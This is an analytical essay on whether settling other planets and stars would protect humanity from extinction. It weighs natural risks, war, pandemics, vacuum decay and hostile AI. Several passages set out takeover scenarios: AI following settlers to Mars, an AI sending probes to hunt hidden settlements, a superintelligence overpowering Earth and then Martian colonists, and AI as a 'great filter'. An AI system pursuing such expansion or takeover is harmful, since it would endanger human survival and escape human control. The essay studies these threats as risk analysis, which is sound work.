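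The physicist Stephen Hawking made a well-known case for settling space while recording lectures for the BBC in 2016. GeekWire reports him saying that a disaster on Earth might be unlikely in any one year, but "becomes a near certainty" over the next thousand or ten thousand years. He argued that people should also be living around other stars by then, so that humanity could survive the loss of Earth. The dangers he listed included nuclear war, climate change and genetically engineered viruses. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Stephen Hawking warns of mankind wiping itself out*, he expected no self-sustaining colonies for at least a hundred years and concluded that people would have to be very careful until then.

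Natural dangers alone could not make such a disaster nearly certain if "disaster" means extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' highest upper limit on natural extinction risk, 1 in 14,000 a year, would give about an even chance of extinction within 10,000 years. Their middle limit, 1 in 87,000, would give an 11 per cent chance. Most of the risk Hawking described must therefore come from disasters that some people would survive, or from dangers that people create. Hawking thought that humanity was increasingly creating the threats it faced, and settlers could take those threats with them.

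Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX, calls Mars "life insurance for life collectively". In Fox News' *Mars is life insurance for life collectively, says Elon Musk*, he says a settlement would provide that insurance only once it could survive if ships from Earth stopped coming for any reason. Fortune (2017) describes a paper in which Musk estimated that this would take at least a million people and 40 to 100 years. His ships would carry 100 people each and could leave every two years, so moving a million people in that time would take an average of 200 to 500 ships each time.

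Musk has since put the Moon ahead of Mars in his plans. In early 2026 he said that SpaceX would first build a "self-growing city" on the Moon, perhaps within ten years, according to Scientific American's *Elon Musk says SpaceX will prioritize a city on the moon*. The Moon is about three days away by rocket, so a city there would be much easier to supply than one on Mars, but also much easier to attack.

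### What Hassabis told Musk

*Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023) reports that in 2012 Musk described settling Mars to Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, as a way to preserve human consciousness after a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list of dangers. Musk decided that Hassabis might be right and invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work.

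Other accounts give Hassabis a sharper reply. In Vanity Fair's version, part of which Taylor reprinted, Hassabis said he was developing superintelligent AI. Musk replied that this was one reason people needed Mars, as a "bolt-hole" in case AI turned on them, and Hassabis answered that AI would simply follow them there. In the New York Times version, which Gizmodo quotes, Hassabis said the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people to Mars and destroy them there too.

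Musk has taken both sides of the question since then. In 2014 he said that Mars would be a poor escape from AI because the catastrophe would probably follow people into space (Geier, 2014, *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you*). By 2023 he was telling Isaacson that reaching Mars had become "far more pressing", and Isaacson marvelled at a conversation about building a colony there before AI destroyed civilisation on Earth. More recently, Firstpost listed unchecked AI among Musk's reasons for wanting a second planet.

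Vanity Fair mentions that Musk can imagine cases in which AI would not follow settlers from Earth. In one such case, an AI would kill the people it still depended on and then break down. Musk's 2014 warning would apply to a self-sufficient AI, which could keep building spacecraft after everyone on Earth had died.

Distant settlements might not escape the danger from AI, because settlers might bring the AI with them. Musk's AI company, xAI, has merged with SpaceX, according to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). In 2025, he planned to send Optimus, his car company's humanoid robot, on the first Starship to Mars and to land people later. If the robots on Mars ran the same AI models as the robots on Earth, a hidden flaw in those models could endanger people on both planets.

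### Six dangers at two distances

The table assumes that the settlement can live without Earth. "Another planet" means one in the solar system, such as Mars.

| Danger | Would people on another planet escape it? | Would people around another star escape it? |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid | Yes. One asteroid cannot hit two planets, and two large strikes close together are extremely unlikely. | Yes. The asteroids that threaten Earth orbit the Sun. |
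| Supervolcano | Yes. The ash and gas stay in Earth's atmosphere. | Yes. Settlers would only have to worry about volcanoes on their own planet. |
| Nuclear war | Probably, if they stay neutral. Smoke and fallout would not reach them, but missiles could within months. | Almost certainly. At Voyager 1's speed, a missile would take about 74,000 years to reach even the nearest star. |
| Engineered pandemic | Perhaps. Musk's average voyage of 115 days would expose most infections, but someone could carry a germ deliberately. | Probably. An infected crew would spend decades on the way, though someone could radio the germ's genetic code to a laboratory there. |
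| Tyranny | Perhaps. A government on Earth could send orders in minutes and soldiers in months. | Probably, if it began on Earth. Soldiers would take decades to arrive, but settlers could create a tyranny of their own. |
| Hostile AI | Probably not. Software could arrive in minutes and machines in months. | Not reliably. Software travels at the speed of light, and probes could be faster than the settlers' ships. |

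Toby Ord makes a similar distinction in *The Precipice*. He says that disease, war, tyranny and the permanent adoption of bad values are correlated across planets, meaning a planet is somewhat more likely to suffer one of them if another planet already has. He describes a few dangers, including unaligned AI, as "almost completely correlated: if they affect one planet, they will likely affect all". He therefore doesn't think settling space would be enough to eliminate the risk.

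Suppose a danger has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone on Earth this century, and the same chance of killing everyone on Mars. If the two chances are independent, the danger has a 1 per cent chance of killing both populations. If everyone on Mars has a 30 per cent chance of dying when everyone on Earth does, the chance of losing both is 3 per cent. If that 30 per cent is instead 95 per cent, the chance of losing both is 9.5 per cent, so settling Mars barely reduces the risk of extinction.

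Ord attributes most of the danger to the last row of the table. He estimates a one-in-six chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century, meaning extinction or another permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. He puts the risk from all natural causes together at one in 10,000, and from nuclear war and climate change at about one in 1,000 each. His estimates are one in 30 for engineered pandemics and one in ten for unaligned AI.

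If an independent settlement on Mars removed all the risk from nature, nuclear war and climate change, Ord's total would fall by only about 0.2 percentage points, from 16.7 to 16.5 per cent. If it also halved the risk from pandemics, the total would be about 14.8 per cent, and AI would make up two-thirds of that. These figures are one person's judgements, and adding them up is crude. But if Ord is roughly right about AI, Mars would offer little protection unless the settlement could also stop AI from reaching it.

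### Cutting off contact

In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Matthew Rendall doubts that AI would reach every settlement. AI, computer viruses and the designs of engineered diseases can spread by radio only if someone receives the signal. Rendall expects some groups to leave Earth because they want to get away from its civilisation, whether for religious, moral or aesthetic reasons or out of fear of such dangers. Many of them would then cut off contact and work hard to stay isolated.

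Rendall accepts that some signals would get through. The totalitarian states of the twentieth century could not stop everyone from listening to foreign radio, and a superintelligent AI might be extremely good at tricking people into tuning in. But with enough settlements, only a few would have to hold out. If ten settlements each independently had a 20 per cent chance of resisting, the chance that at least one would resist is 89 per cent. The chance would be much lower if they all used the same kind of receiver and the AI found a way into it.

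An isolated settlement would also lose the protection of its neighbours, who could not replace it without knowing that it had died out. If ten isolated settlements each had a 10 per cent chance of dying out every century, the last would disappear after about 28 centuries on average.

Rendall also suggests that some settlements might give up modern technology, or lose it in a catastrophe, and then survive for a long time. They would have no computers for an AI to take over. But without pumps and airtight seals, they would need a planet with breathable air, and astronomers have not found one other than Earth.

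A commenter on Rendall's essay asked why a hostile AI would need a receiver at all. Automated probes are far easier to send a long way than colonies, so an AI that wanted to kill the settlers could send probes after them. Rendall replied that an AI would need strange motives to do this. He also thought distance would favour the defenders, provided they could detect an approaching probe.

The commenter was not persuaded, at least about the solar system. Even today's spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years, and a settlement there would be much more fragile than Earth. The commenter also pointed out that an AI would have no special reason to kill an isolated tribe on Earth, such as the Sentinelese in the Indian Ocean. If it killed them anyway to take every available resource, it would have the same reason to take Pluto's.

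So Rendall's argument holds for an AI that spreads only as software, and for one that has no use for distant planets. But an AI that expanded for energy and raw materials would eventually arrive even if nobody answered its signals. The outcome would then depend on whether it cared about people even slightly.

### A chase between the stars

Suppose settlers leave the solar system at 10 per cent of the speed of light, and 100 years later a hostile AI sends a probe after them at 50 per cent. By then the settlers are 10 light years away. Every year the probe travels half a light year and the settlers travel a tenth, so the time it needs to catch them is:

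10 ÷ (0.5 − 0.1) = 25 years

The probe catches them 25 years after its launch, when both are 12.5 light years from Earth. This calculation ignores the time each craft needs to speed up. Settlers going to Proxima Centauri would have arrived long before that, 42 years after their own departure. The probe would get there 8.4 years after its launch, when the settlement was 66 years old.

A radio warning sent at launch would reach the fleeing ship after about 11 years, leaving the crew 14 years to prepare. They could try to go faster, but if the ship had only enough fuel left to slow down at its destination, using any of it to speed up would leave the ship unable to stop.

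If the probe were no faster than the settlers, it would stay 10 light years behind them while they kept moving. But they would have to stop somewhere to live, and it would arrive 100 years after they did. Some of them could build another ship and move on. If this took them 50 years at each star, and the probe took one year to copy itself and continue, it would be only two years behind them when they reached their third star.

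The probe would probably be faster because it could be much lighter. Getting a one-tonne probe to 50 per cent of the speed of light would take about eight days' worth of the energy the world now uses, compared with more than 7,000 years' worth to get a world ship of 10 million tonnes to 10 per cent. (Both figures leave out fuel and losses.)

Settlers already living around another star would have more or less warning depending on the probe's speed. Thorstad, the philosopher whose argument about extinction risk comes later, cites the astronomer Milan Ćirković's point that people spread over many light years might have years to prepare for a danger, because nothing travels faster than light. If the settlement is D light years away and the probe travels at a fraction v of the speed of light, news of the launch arrives ahead of it by:

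D ÷ v − D years

If an attack launched from the Solar System travelled at half the speed of light, people at Proxima Centauri would have about four years' warning. At 80 per cent, the speed of the intergalactic probes in Armstrong and Sandberg's design, they would have about one year, and at 99 per cent just over two weeks. They would get this warning only if somebody sent it or they saw the launch themselves.

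### Could the settlers hide?

A small settlement might be hard to spot from another star. By Turyshev's figures, 1,000 people who made their own equipment would use about 20 megawatts, and the resulting heat would be very faint beside the light of their sun.

Their departure would be much harder to conceal. If the world ship took ten years to reach a tenth of the speed of light, it would need an average of about 14,000 terawatts, roughly 700 times the power the world now uses. Stopping would take a similar effort. An AI on Earth could also look up the ship's announced destination. The settlers could change course once they were out of sight, but only if they had brought enough fuel.

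An AI that had lost track of distant settlements could search for them. There are more than 10,000 stars within 100 light years of the Sun. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, sending one of their probes to each of these stars would take less energy than the Sun emits in a second. An AI that had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could easily supply that much, but one with only Earth's power stations could not.

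The settlers' descendants would have to stay quiet as well. If there were a 1 per cent chance each century that somebody sent out a powerful signal, the chance of 10,000 years of silence would be only about 37 per cent. Hiding would therefore give the settlers time, which they might use to build defences. If they relied on their own superintelligent AI for defence, as Rendall suggests, they would first need to know that it would protect them.

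### Would AI come before the settlements?

The 100-year head start in the chase assumes that people leave before a hostile AI exists. The astronomer Michael Garrett argued in 2024 that civilisations may usually develop dangerous AI first. His paper, *Is artificial intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare in the universe?*, tries to explain why searches for alien signals have found nothing. A "great filter" is a step that very few civilisations survive.

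Garrett assumes that AI develops much faster than space travel. Better software can produce still better software within months, while spacecraft need enormous amounts of energy and have to keep fragile bodies alive. If superintelligent AI destroys most civilisations before they have a stable home on more than one planet, a technological civilisation might typically last less than 200 years. If a new civilisation began broadcasting somewhere in the Milky Way every ten years and each lasted 200 years, only about 20 would exist at any one time, and they would be very hard to find among more than 100 billion stars.

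The silence is weak evidence for this explanation because we would also expect it if nuclear war ended civilisations just as quickly, or if intelligent life hardly ever began. Garrett's explanation also requires the AI to disappear, since a self-sufficient AI that outlived its makers could build machines that astronomers would notice. He suggests that AI systems fighting for rival nations might destroy the whole civilisation, including themselves.

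His point about timing does not depend on aliens, and the forecasts for humanity mostly support it. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years. Musk estimates that Mars could become self-sustaining 40 to 100 years after the first ship goes there. In 2017 he hoped to send that ship as soon as 2023, but by 2025 he was planning to send it at the end of 2026. Hein and colleagues do not expect anyone to be able to afford a world ship before about 2300. If Lee is right in guessing that self-sufficient AI will take 50 years, Mars could become self-sustaining slightly sooner, but only at the fast end of Musk's range.

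Garrett concludes that people should regulate AI quickly and also hurry to settle other planets. These aims may conflict, because the surest way to speed up settlement would be to develop robots that can mine, build and repair with little human help. Developing them would also bring AI much closer to self-sufficiency.

### Thorstad and the time of perils

Even settlements safe from every danger on Earth might come too late. The philosopher David Thorstad raises this problem in *High risk, low reward*, a paper about the value of reducing extinction risk. Many people who think the risk is high also think that reducing it is astronomically more valuable than fighting poverty, because so many future lives are at stake. Thorstad argues that a high risk is a reason to doubt that reducing it is so valuable.

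In his simplest model, every century of human life is worth the same amount, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future beyond today is then:

v(1 − r) ÷ r

The future is worth only four centuries of human life if the risk is 20 per cent a century, but 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose people could halve the risk this century but not in any later one. If the risk starts at 20 per cent per century, their chance of surviving this century rises by 10 percentage points. Surviving it gives them an expected five centuries, this one and four more, so the average gain is half a century. If the risk starts at 2 per cent, their chance rises by only 1 percentage point, but surviving gives them an expected 50 centuries, so the average gain is again half a century. Eliminating this century's risk completely would add an average of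 only one century in either case.

In Bostrom's view, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. In Thorstad's model, where the risk is 20 per cent every century, a one-point cut this century is worth only about five years. Bostrom's figure depends on humanity having a good chance of a very long future, which it would not have if it faced a 20 per cent risk every century.

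They could have one if the danger were temporary. The time of perils hypothesis, which goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan, holds that the risk of extinction is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 per cent chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first has a 64 per cent chance of a long life afterwards and should do almost anything to improve that chance, while the second will almost certainly die whatever she does.

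If the perils last N centuries and V is the value of the safe future after them, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth:

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × V

Most of the value comes from the second part, which shrinks quickly as N grows. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent a century during the perils and 0.1 per cent afterwards. A 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is worth 16 centuries of human life if the perils last two centuries, 2.8 if they last ten, and 0.1 if they last 50. (A draft of the paper says 160 for the first case, but its own formula gives that answer only if the later risk is 0.01 per cent.)

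### Why Thorstad doubts that space would end it

Thorstad considers several ways the perils might end. People might grow wiser, or richer societies might spend more on safety, but he finds neither argument strong enough to support the enormous fall in risk that the hypothesis requires. He agrees that settling other planets would greatly reduce the danger from asteroids and volcanoes, but people who think the total risk is high mostly blame engineered diseases and AI. He finds it hard to believe that a superintelligent machine could take control of all life on Earth and then fail to defeat "a few stubborn Martian colonists".

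He allows that people spread over many star systems might one day be safer, but he expects this to take many millennia, and the perils would have to end much sooner. At a risk of 20 per cent a century, humanity would have about an even chance of lasting the three centuries or so until 2300, the earliest date given for a world ship, and only about one chance in nine of lasting ten centuries, by which time the first ships might have founded a few settlements.

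Settlement could add value even if it never made anyone safer, because more people could live good lives. If settlers spread in every direction at a steady speed, the space they filled would grow with the cube of time. Thorstad calculates that if the value of each century grew in the same way, a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk would be worth about 60 centuries, even with a 20 per cent risk in every later century. He urges caution because the expansion would have to begin soon and population forecasts point to fewer people.

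Rendall answers that only a minority of settlements would have to survive for humanity to have a very long future. That is a good reply to the claim that settling space could never end the perils, but it doesn't mean the settlements would be built any sooner. Rendall thinks ten settlements within the solar system might be enough, since some would probably cut themselves off, and these could exist centuries before any around other stars. But a hostile AI could also reach them more easily than more distant settlements.

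Rendall also objects that Thorstad leaves out the effects of AI, which is only partly right. Thorstad counts AI among the dangers, but in a footnote he sets aside the possibility that AI could end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage all the other risks. If that happened, people on Earth could become safe before anyone left for another star, provided the entity could be trusted.

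## Could expansion create dangers that distance does not stop?

Each new settlement gives humanity another chance to survive a disaster, but also adds a place where one could start. Its people might build terrible weapons, run a dangerous experiment or create a hostile AI. People elsewhere could resettle the ruins if the harm stayed local, but if it spread, one settlement's mistake would endanger everyone.

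### Neighbours who cannot trust one another

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that settling space would pose severe threats to humanity. According to The Space Review's *Not so dark skies*, he concludes that people should not do it at all, or at least not for several centuries. In *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (2023), the philosopher Joseph Gottlieb lists six ways Deudney thinks expansion within the solar system would add to the danger. Settlers would find new reasons and means to fight. They could turn natural hazards into weapons, since equipment that pushes an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. Restrictions on dangerous technology might lapse, and tyrants might find it easier to rule. Populations might grow so different that they became alien to one another. New technology would also bring unforeseen hazards.

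Émile Torres, then writing as Phil Torres, extended this argument to settlements around other stars in Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018). Evolution would slowly make the people of separate settlements different from one another, and technology would change their bodies and brains much faster. Each settlement would also develop its own languages, religions and governments. Eventually the people of one settlement might not understand those of another, or might doubt that they were conscious and see nothing wrong with killing them.

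Even peaceful settlements could slide into war through what international relations scholars call the security dilemma. Suppose one settlement builds powerful lasers to destroy incoming rocks. Its neighbours can't tell whether the lasers are meant for rocks or for them, so they build weapons of their own, and the first settlement responds by building more lasers.

On Earth, a government can often break this cycle by policing both sides. Torres thinks space is too big for that. If a war broke out around the star Gliese 581, about 20 light years away, people on Earth would hear of it 20 years later, and police travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take another 80 years to arrive. Kevin Kohler, whom Gottlieb cites, estimates from the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires that a government can hold territory only if a message can cross it in about three months and an army in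 about six. By that estimate, Mars is close enough to govern from Earth, but Proxima Centauri is too far away.

Settlements could instead threaten to destroy anyone who attacked them. Torres doubts this would work with billions of possible attackers, because the victim might never learn who had attacked it. A settlement that feared its neighbour might then decide that striking first was safer than waiting.

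### Would anyone fight a war between the stars?

Milan Ćirković (2019), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, replies that such a war would rarely be worth fighting. Defenders would know their own star system and have supplies at hand, while attackers would have to bring everything across light years. If the defenders were losing, they could destroy whatever the attackers had come to take. Anyone who wanted raw materials would do better to go to one of the billions of undefended stars.

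This is a good answer to fears of conquest for profit, but a weaker one to Torres, in whose scenario settlements attack out of fear. Ćirković argues that human aggression comes from natural selection, and that beings who could copy and redesign their own minds would leave it behind. But the security dilemma requires only mistrust, which peaceful beings could feel too.

Ćirković is also less worried by slow communication, especially if people come to live much longer. For someone who lived 1,000 years, waiting 4.2 years for news from Proxima Centauri would take up the same share of a lifetime as four months does for someone who lives to 80. Longer lives might help a distant government keep its citizens' loyalty, but they would not make a war unfold more slowly.

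Torres mentions weapons that could destroy whole galaxies, and Ćirković considers these fanciful. To scatter the stars of the Milky Way, a weapon would have to release about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, the energy from converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns, and would take at least ten million years to work. But an attacker who only wanted to kill the inhabitants would not need to scatter the stars, and could use far less energy if the weapon copied itself.

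Ćirković also objects that people will grow more diverse on Earth, where their enemies live much closer, so anyone who thinks diversity leads to war would have to suppress it there too. He points out that many of history's worst atrocities came from attempts to impose uniformity. He is right that such a policy would be dangerous, but opposing settlement does not require it, because a government could forbid starships without telling people what to believe.

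His case for the defence depends on the distance between stars, so it applies much less to settlements on Mars or in the asteroid belt, the ones Deudney mainly has in mind.

### Gottlieb's way of weighing the two sides

Gottlieb asks to what extent settlement would divide humanity into "pockets" that a single catastrophe could not destroy together, what new dangers it would create, and how both answers change with the travel time between pockets. Longer journeys make it harder for a catastrophe to spread but also harder for anyone to keep order.

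He also counts suffering, since a future could be long and terrible. He borrows a test in which you imagine a world where 100 people suffer extremely and everyone else lives in a utopia, then decide how many happy people it would need before you would create it. If your answer is 10,000, you give suffering 100 times the weight of happiness. With that weight, you should mainly try to prevent extinction if you expect the future to contain 1,000 times as much happiness as suffering. If you expect only ten times as much, you should mainly try to make the future better, and you might oppose settlement even if it made extinction less likely.

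Gottlieb thinks Deudney overstates several of the dangers. People will develop technologies that alter the human body whether or not anyone leaves Earth, and remote laboratories might be safer places to test them. Settlers would also have no reason to relax their rules on superintelligent AI if they knew that distance could not protect them from it.

He is less convincing about asteroids. He argues that bases around the solar system could reach dangerous asteroids sooner, so the lower risk of a natural impact might make up for a higher risk of a deliberate one. But Ćirković gives the traditional estimate of the chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity as about one in 100 million a year, or one in a million a century. Even a perfect defence could not reduce the risk by more than that, and if it raised the chance of a deliberate extinction-level strike by two in a million a century, people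 would be less safe.

If pressed, Gottlieb would say that people should settle space, though he is not very confident. His framework is more useful than his verdict because it shows that the answer could depend on the kind of settlement.

### Dangers that spread without limit

Jordan Stone (2025) is more pessimistic in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*. His argument applies even if most settlements are peaceful and careful. He sets aside local disasters, such as volcanic eruptions and supernovae, because a large enough civilisation would survive them. He focuses instead on dangers that start in one place and can spread until they have destroyed settlements everywhere.

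A self-replicating probe that killed people could be a danger that distance does not stop, because its copies could reach every settlement without further help from whoever launched it. At a tenth of the speed of light, probes would take about a million years to cross the Milky Way. Probes might also become dangerous by accident. If explorers filled the galaxy with 100 billion probes meant to be harmless, and one in a billion had a copying error that made it attack people, about 100 would be dangerous, and each could make more.

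In a comment replying to Stone, Lukas Finnveden doubts that probes could end an advanced civilisation, because its people could watch for them and destroy them before they had built much. Spotting and destroying probes would be easier around settled stars than empty ones. Ćirković argues that plunder is pointless because there are billions of undefended stars, but hostile probes could multiply around those stars.

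Vacuum decay would give people no time to respond. Physicists use "vacuum" to mean the lowest-energy state of the fields that fill space. The present vacuum may be only metastable, like a ball resting in a hollow partway down a hill. If the fields in one tiny region dropped to a lower state, they would form a bubble that expanded at almost the speed of light, so any warning would arrive at practically the same moment as the bubble. Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe* explains that matter as we know it could not exist inside the bubble.

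Such a bubble might form by chance. Quanta Magazine's *Vacuum of Space to Decay Sooner Than Expected (but Still Not Soon)* (2024) reports that this may happen 10,000 times sooner than physicists expected, but still not for an extremely long time. Even so, if the risk never fell, humanity could not survive indefinitely in any one galaxy.

The more urgent question is whether a settlement could cause vacuum decay. *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (Stone, Saleh and colleagues, 2025) reports replies from 20 of the 105 experts approached. On average, they put the chance that the vacuum is metastable at 45.6 per cent. Six answered 50 per cent, often to say that nobody knows, while seven answered at least 70 per cent and seven at most 10 per cent. Most agreed that the Standard Model, the current theory of particles, predicts a metastable vacuum, but they disagreed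 about whether to trust it at energies far beyond any experiment.

The experts then estimated the chance that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger the decay if the vacuum is metastable. Eleven said zero, and five said 90 per cent or more. Stone and colleagues report an average of 18.8 per cent, but this seems wrong, because the individual answers they describe imply an average of at least 25 per cent. Either figure would make the overall chance that technology could cause vacuum decay roughly one in ten, though an average is a poor summary of such divided answers.

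Some of those who answered zero argued that the early universe was so hot that it would already have triggered any decay that technology could. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because nobody would be here to consider it if that decay had happened. Those at the other extreme argued that sufficiently advanced technology can do anything the laws of physics allow. Finnveden's counterexample is a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms. Physicists can predict how it would behave, but nobody could build one, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms. The lower-energy vacuum might likewise exist but be impossible to reach.

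None of this is a reason to worry about today's particle colliders. Stone and colleagues stress that their survey has no bearing on the safety of existing or planned laboratories. The machines their experts imagined included an accelerator as large as the Sun.

Hostile superintelligence is the third danger that Stone takes especially seriously. He thinks a trustworthy superintelligence in one star system would not make people there safe, because somebody in another could still create a hostile one. If it did not care about its own survival, threats would not deter it, and it might trigger vacuum decay or release killer probes. Stone thinks somebody might do this to end suffering across the galaxy.

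The table gives his personal guesses for everything on his list.

| Danger | Chance that it is possible | Chance that it would end a galactic civilisation if it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% |
| Strange matter, which might convert ordinary matter on contact | 20% | 80% |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% |
| Decay of the particles in atoms | 10% | 100% |
| Time travel | 10% | 50% |
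| Changes to the constants of physics | 10% | 100% |
| Contact with other universes | 10% | 100% |
| Collapse of society or its values | 10% | 100% |
| Superintelligent AI | 100% | 80% |
| Conflict with aliens | 75% | 90% |

Stone says a cautious estimate for the most speculative physics would be 1 per cent rather than 10. His 50 per cent for vacuum decay is also much higher than the survey supports, because he treats it as certain that technology could trigger the decay if the vacuum is metastable. Finnveden says a social collapse would not necessarily spread from one star to another.

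If all the guesses were correct and independent, there would be a more than 99 per cent chance that at least one of these dangers is both possible and able to end a galactic civilisation. Leaving out probes, AI and aliens would lower the chance to about 74 per cent. Also using one in ten for vacuum decay would lower it to about 53 per cent, most of which would come from figures that Stone says might be too high. His case is therefore much stronger if intelligent attackers can usually defeat defenders.

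### Could the target dodge?

Stone believes that expansion could create dangers that distance does not stop. He points out that countries take centuries to build, but nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour. He assumes that technology will be offence-dominant, meaning that it makes destroying something easier than protecting it, and that at the limits of technology, weapons will overcome every defence.

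Finnveden thinks defence is more likely to win. To destroy something from far away, an attacker has to concentrate a lot of energy on a small target, and the target can move unpredictably. An attacker near the Sun sees a space habitat at Proxima Centauri as it was 4.2 years ago, and a laser beam takes another 4.2 years to get there. If the habitat changes its speed by one metre a second, slower than walking pace, at the start of those 8.4 years, it will be about 265,000 kilometres from where the attacker expected when the beam arrives.

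That would defeat a narrow beam, but a very powerful attacker could use a wide one. If an AI put the Sun's entire output into a beam that covered everywhere the habitat might have gone, the light would still be more than a million times as strong as sunlight on Earth. To be safe, the habitat would have to change its speed by about 1.1 kilometres a second, so that the beam had to cover such a large area that it would be no brighter than sunlight on Earth. Engineers could probably build a habitat that did this.

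A planet could not dodge, so people who wanted to would have to live in habitats. Dodging would also be less useful against a probe that could steer. Finnveden presents this as only one argument and puts the chance that offence wins at somewhat under 50 per cent, but no defence would help against vacuum decay.

### Small chances in many places

Stone's other main claim is that even a very unlikely disaster becomes almost certain if enough settlements could start it and enough time passes. Suppose people settle 100 million star systems, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance per century of starting a disaster that destroys them all. The chance that none does so in a given century is:

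(1 − 10⁻⁹)^100,000,000 ≈ 0.905

Humanity would have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving each century, but only a 37 per cent chance of surviving ten and a 0.005 per cent chance of surviving 100.

A safety standard that seems reasonable could become useless if there are many settlements. Ćirković describes a rule called the asteroid test, under which a man-made risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the largest unavoidable natural risk, about one in 100 million a year. If 100 million star systems each had that chance of starting a galaxy-wide disaster, one would start about once a year.

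The calculation assumes that the disaster is possible. One of Stone's readers objected that he treated the risks as more independent than they are. If technology cannot trigger vacuum decay, for example, no number of settlements will do so. If there is a one-in-ten chance that it can, humanity has at least a nine-in-ten chance of escaping that danger for ever. Stone's near-certainty therefore applies only if at least one such danger is real and people cannot prevent it. He later said that the "probably" in his title meant just over 50 per cent.

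### How many settlements would be safest?

Settlements protect people from local disasters but add to the risk of spreading ones, so there may be a safest number. Toby Ord worked out an example in a comment on Stone's essay. Each settlement has a 10 per cent chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying all of them. Survivors resettle any world that dies. With N settlements, the chance of extinction in a century is roughly:

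0.1ᴺ + N ÷ 1,000,000

The table gives this as chances in a million per century.

| Settlements | All die in separate local disasters | One starts a disaster that kills all | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 1 | 100,001 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 2 | 10,002 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 7 | 0.1 | 7 | 7.1 |
| 100 | Practically 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | Practically 0 | 632,000 | 632,000 |

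(The simple formula overstates the risk for very large numbers, so the last row allows for the chance that more than one settlement starts a disaster.)

Six settlements are safest. Adding the sixth lowers the chance of losing everyone to local disasters by nine in a million and raises the chance of a spreading disaster by one in a million. Adding a seventh lowers the first risk by only 0.9 in a million and raises the second by another one in a million, so the total risk rises. With about 105,000 settlements, humanity would be back to the 10 per cent risk it faced with a single world.

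Ord calls the model overly simple and his numbers arbitrary, but the safest number of settlements changes little with the size of the spreading risk. If each settlement had only a one-in-a-trillion chance of destroying the rest, the safest number would be 12. A civilisation could safely be much larger, since even a billion settlements would then create only a 0.1 per cent risk per century.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes to make humanity survive for ever by adding more and more settlements. Each new settlement would raise the risk of a disaster that spreads to the others, unless all the settlements kept becoming safer. Ord calculates that keeping the total risk to 1 per cent a century across 100 billion settled worlds would require each world's share of that risk to be about one in ten trillion a century.

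He suggests that most settlements could be places where nobody can start such a disaster. Some might contain only machines that collect energy. In others, people might live happily with simple technology, or in virtual worlds from which they can't affect anything outside. Ord also thinks that adding people is less dangerous than adding independent governments, because a well-run star system can restrain even its most reckless citizen, but there may be no way to restrain the most reckless star system in the galaxy. Stone would ban interstellar travel until people had designed a government that could restrain star systems.

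### Moving out of reach

Another reader of Stone's essay, Jelle Donders, suggested that settlers might outrun the danger. He reasoned that probes leaving the Earth in opposite directions at nearly the speed of light would separate at nearly twice that speed, and nothing that happened to one could ever affect the other.

This is wrong, because speeds close to that of light do not simply add up. Dan Keys pointed out that two probes leaving at 70 per cent of the speed of light would move at only about 94 per cent relative to each other:

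(0.7 + 0.7) ÷ (1 + 0.7 × 0.7) ≈ 0.94

A bubble of vacuum decay that began near one of them would therefore catch the other eventually if space were not expanding.

But space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so the distance to a far-off galaxy can grow too quickly for light sent towards it ever to arrive. The limit beyond which this happens is called a cosmic horizon. Ord puts it at 16.5 billion light years for anything that leaves the Earth today. Each year of delay initially reduces that distance by about one light year.

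A ship leaving today at 95 per cent of the speed of light could in principle reach a galaxy that is now 15 billion light years away. Anything that started on Earth more than about 1.6 billion years from now could not reach it, even at the speed of light. The travellers would therefore be safe from a disaster that started on Earth after that time, but not from an earlier one. Donders accepted the correction and imagined a civilisation surviving as a thin shell of settlements around a growing dead zone.

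The horizon gives no protection to people within our own group of galaxies, which includes the Milky Way and Andromeda, because gravity holds the group together. All other groups will be out of reach in roughly 150 billion years. To have an even chance of avoiding a disaster that spreads between groups until then, humanity would have to keep its average risk below about one in two billion per century. After that, a spreading danger could still kill everyone in the group where it began.

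Even this protection requires the expansion to keep accelerating. Recent results from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument hint that dark energy, which drives the acceleration, may change over time, according to the Perimeter Institute.

### If someone else is out there

Everything so far assumes, as Torres does explicitly, that humanity alone decides whether anyone settles the galaxy. If other civilisations exist, people could give up interstellar travel and still die in a disaster that one of them started. Stone goes further, saying that if aliens exist, "there is no long-term future".

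Ćirković turns this into an argument for expansion. If Torres is right that spacefaring civilisations fight one another with terrible weapons, an Earth whose people stayed home would be an easy target. Spreading out would help if the aliens used weapons that strike one star at a time, but if they triggered vacuum decay, it would save only people too far away for the decay ever to reach them.

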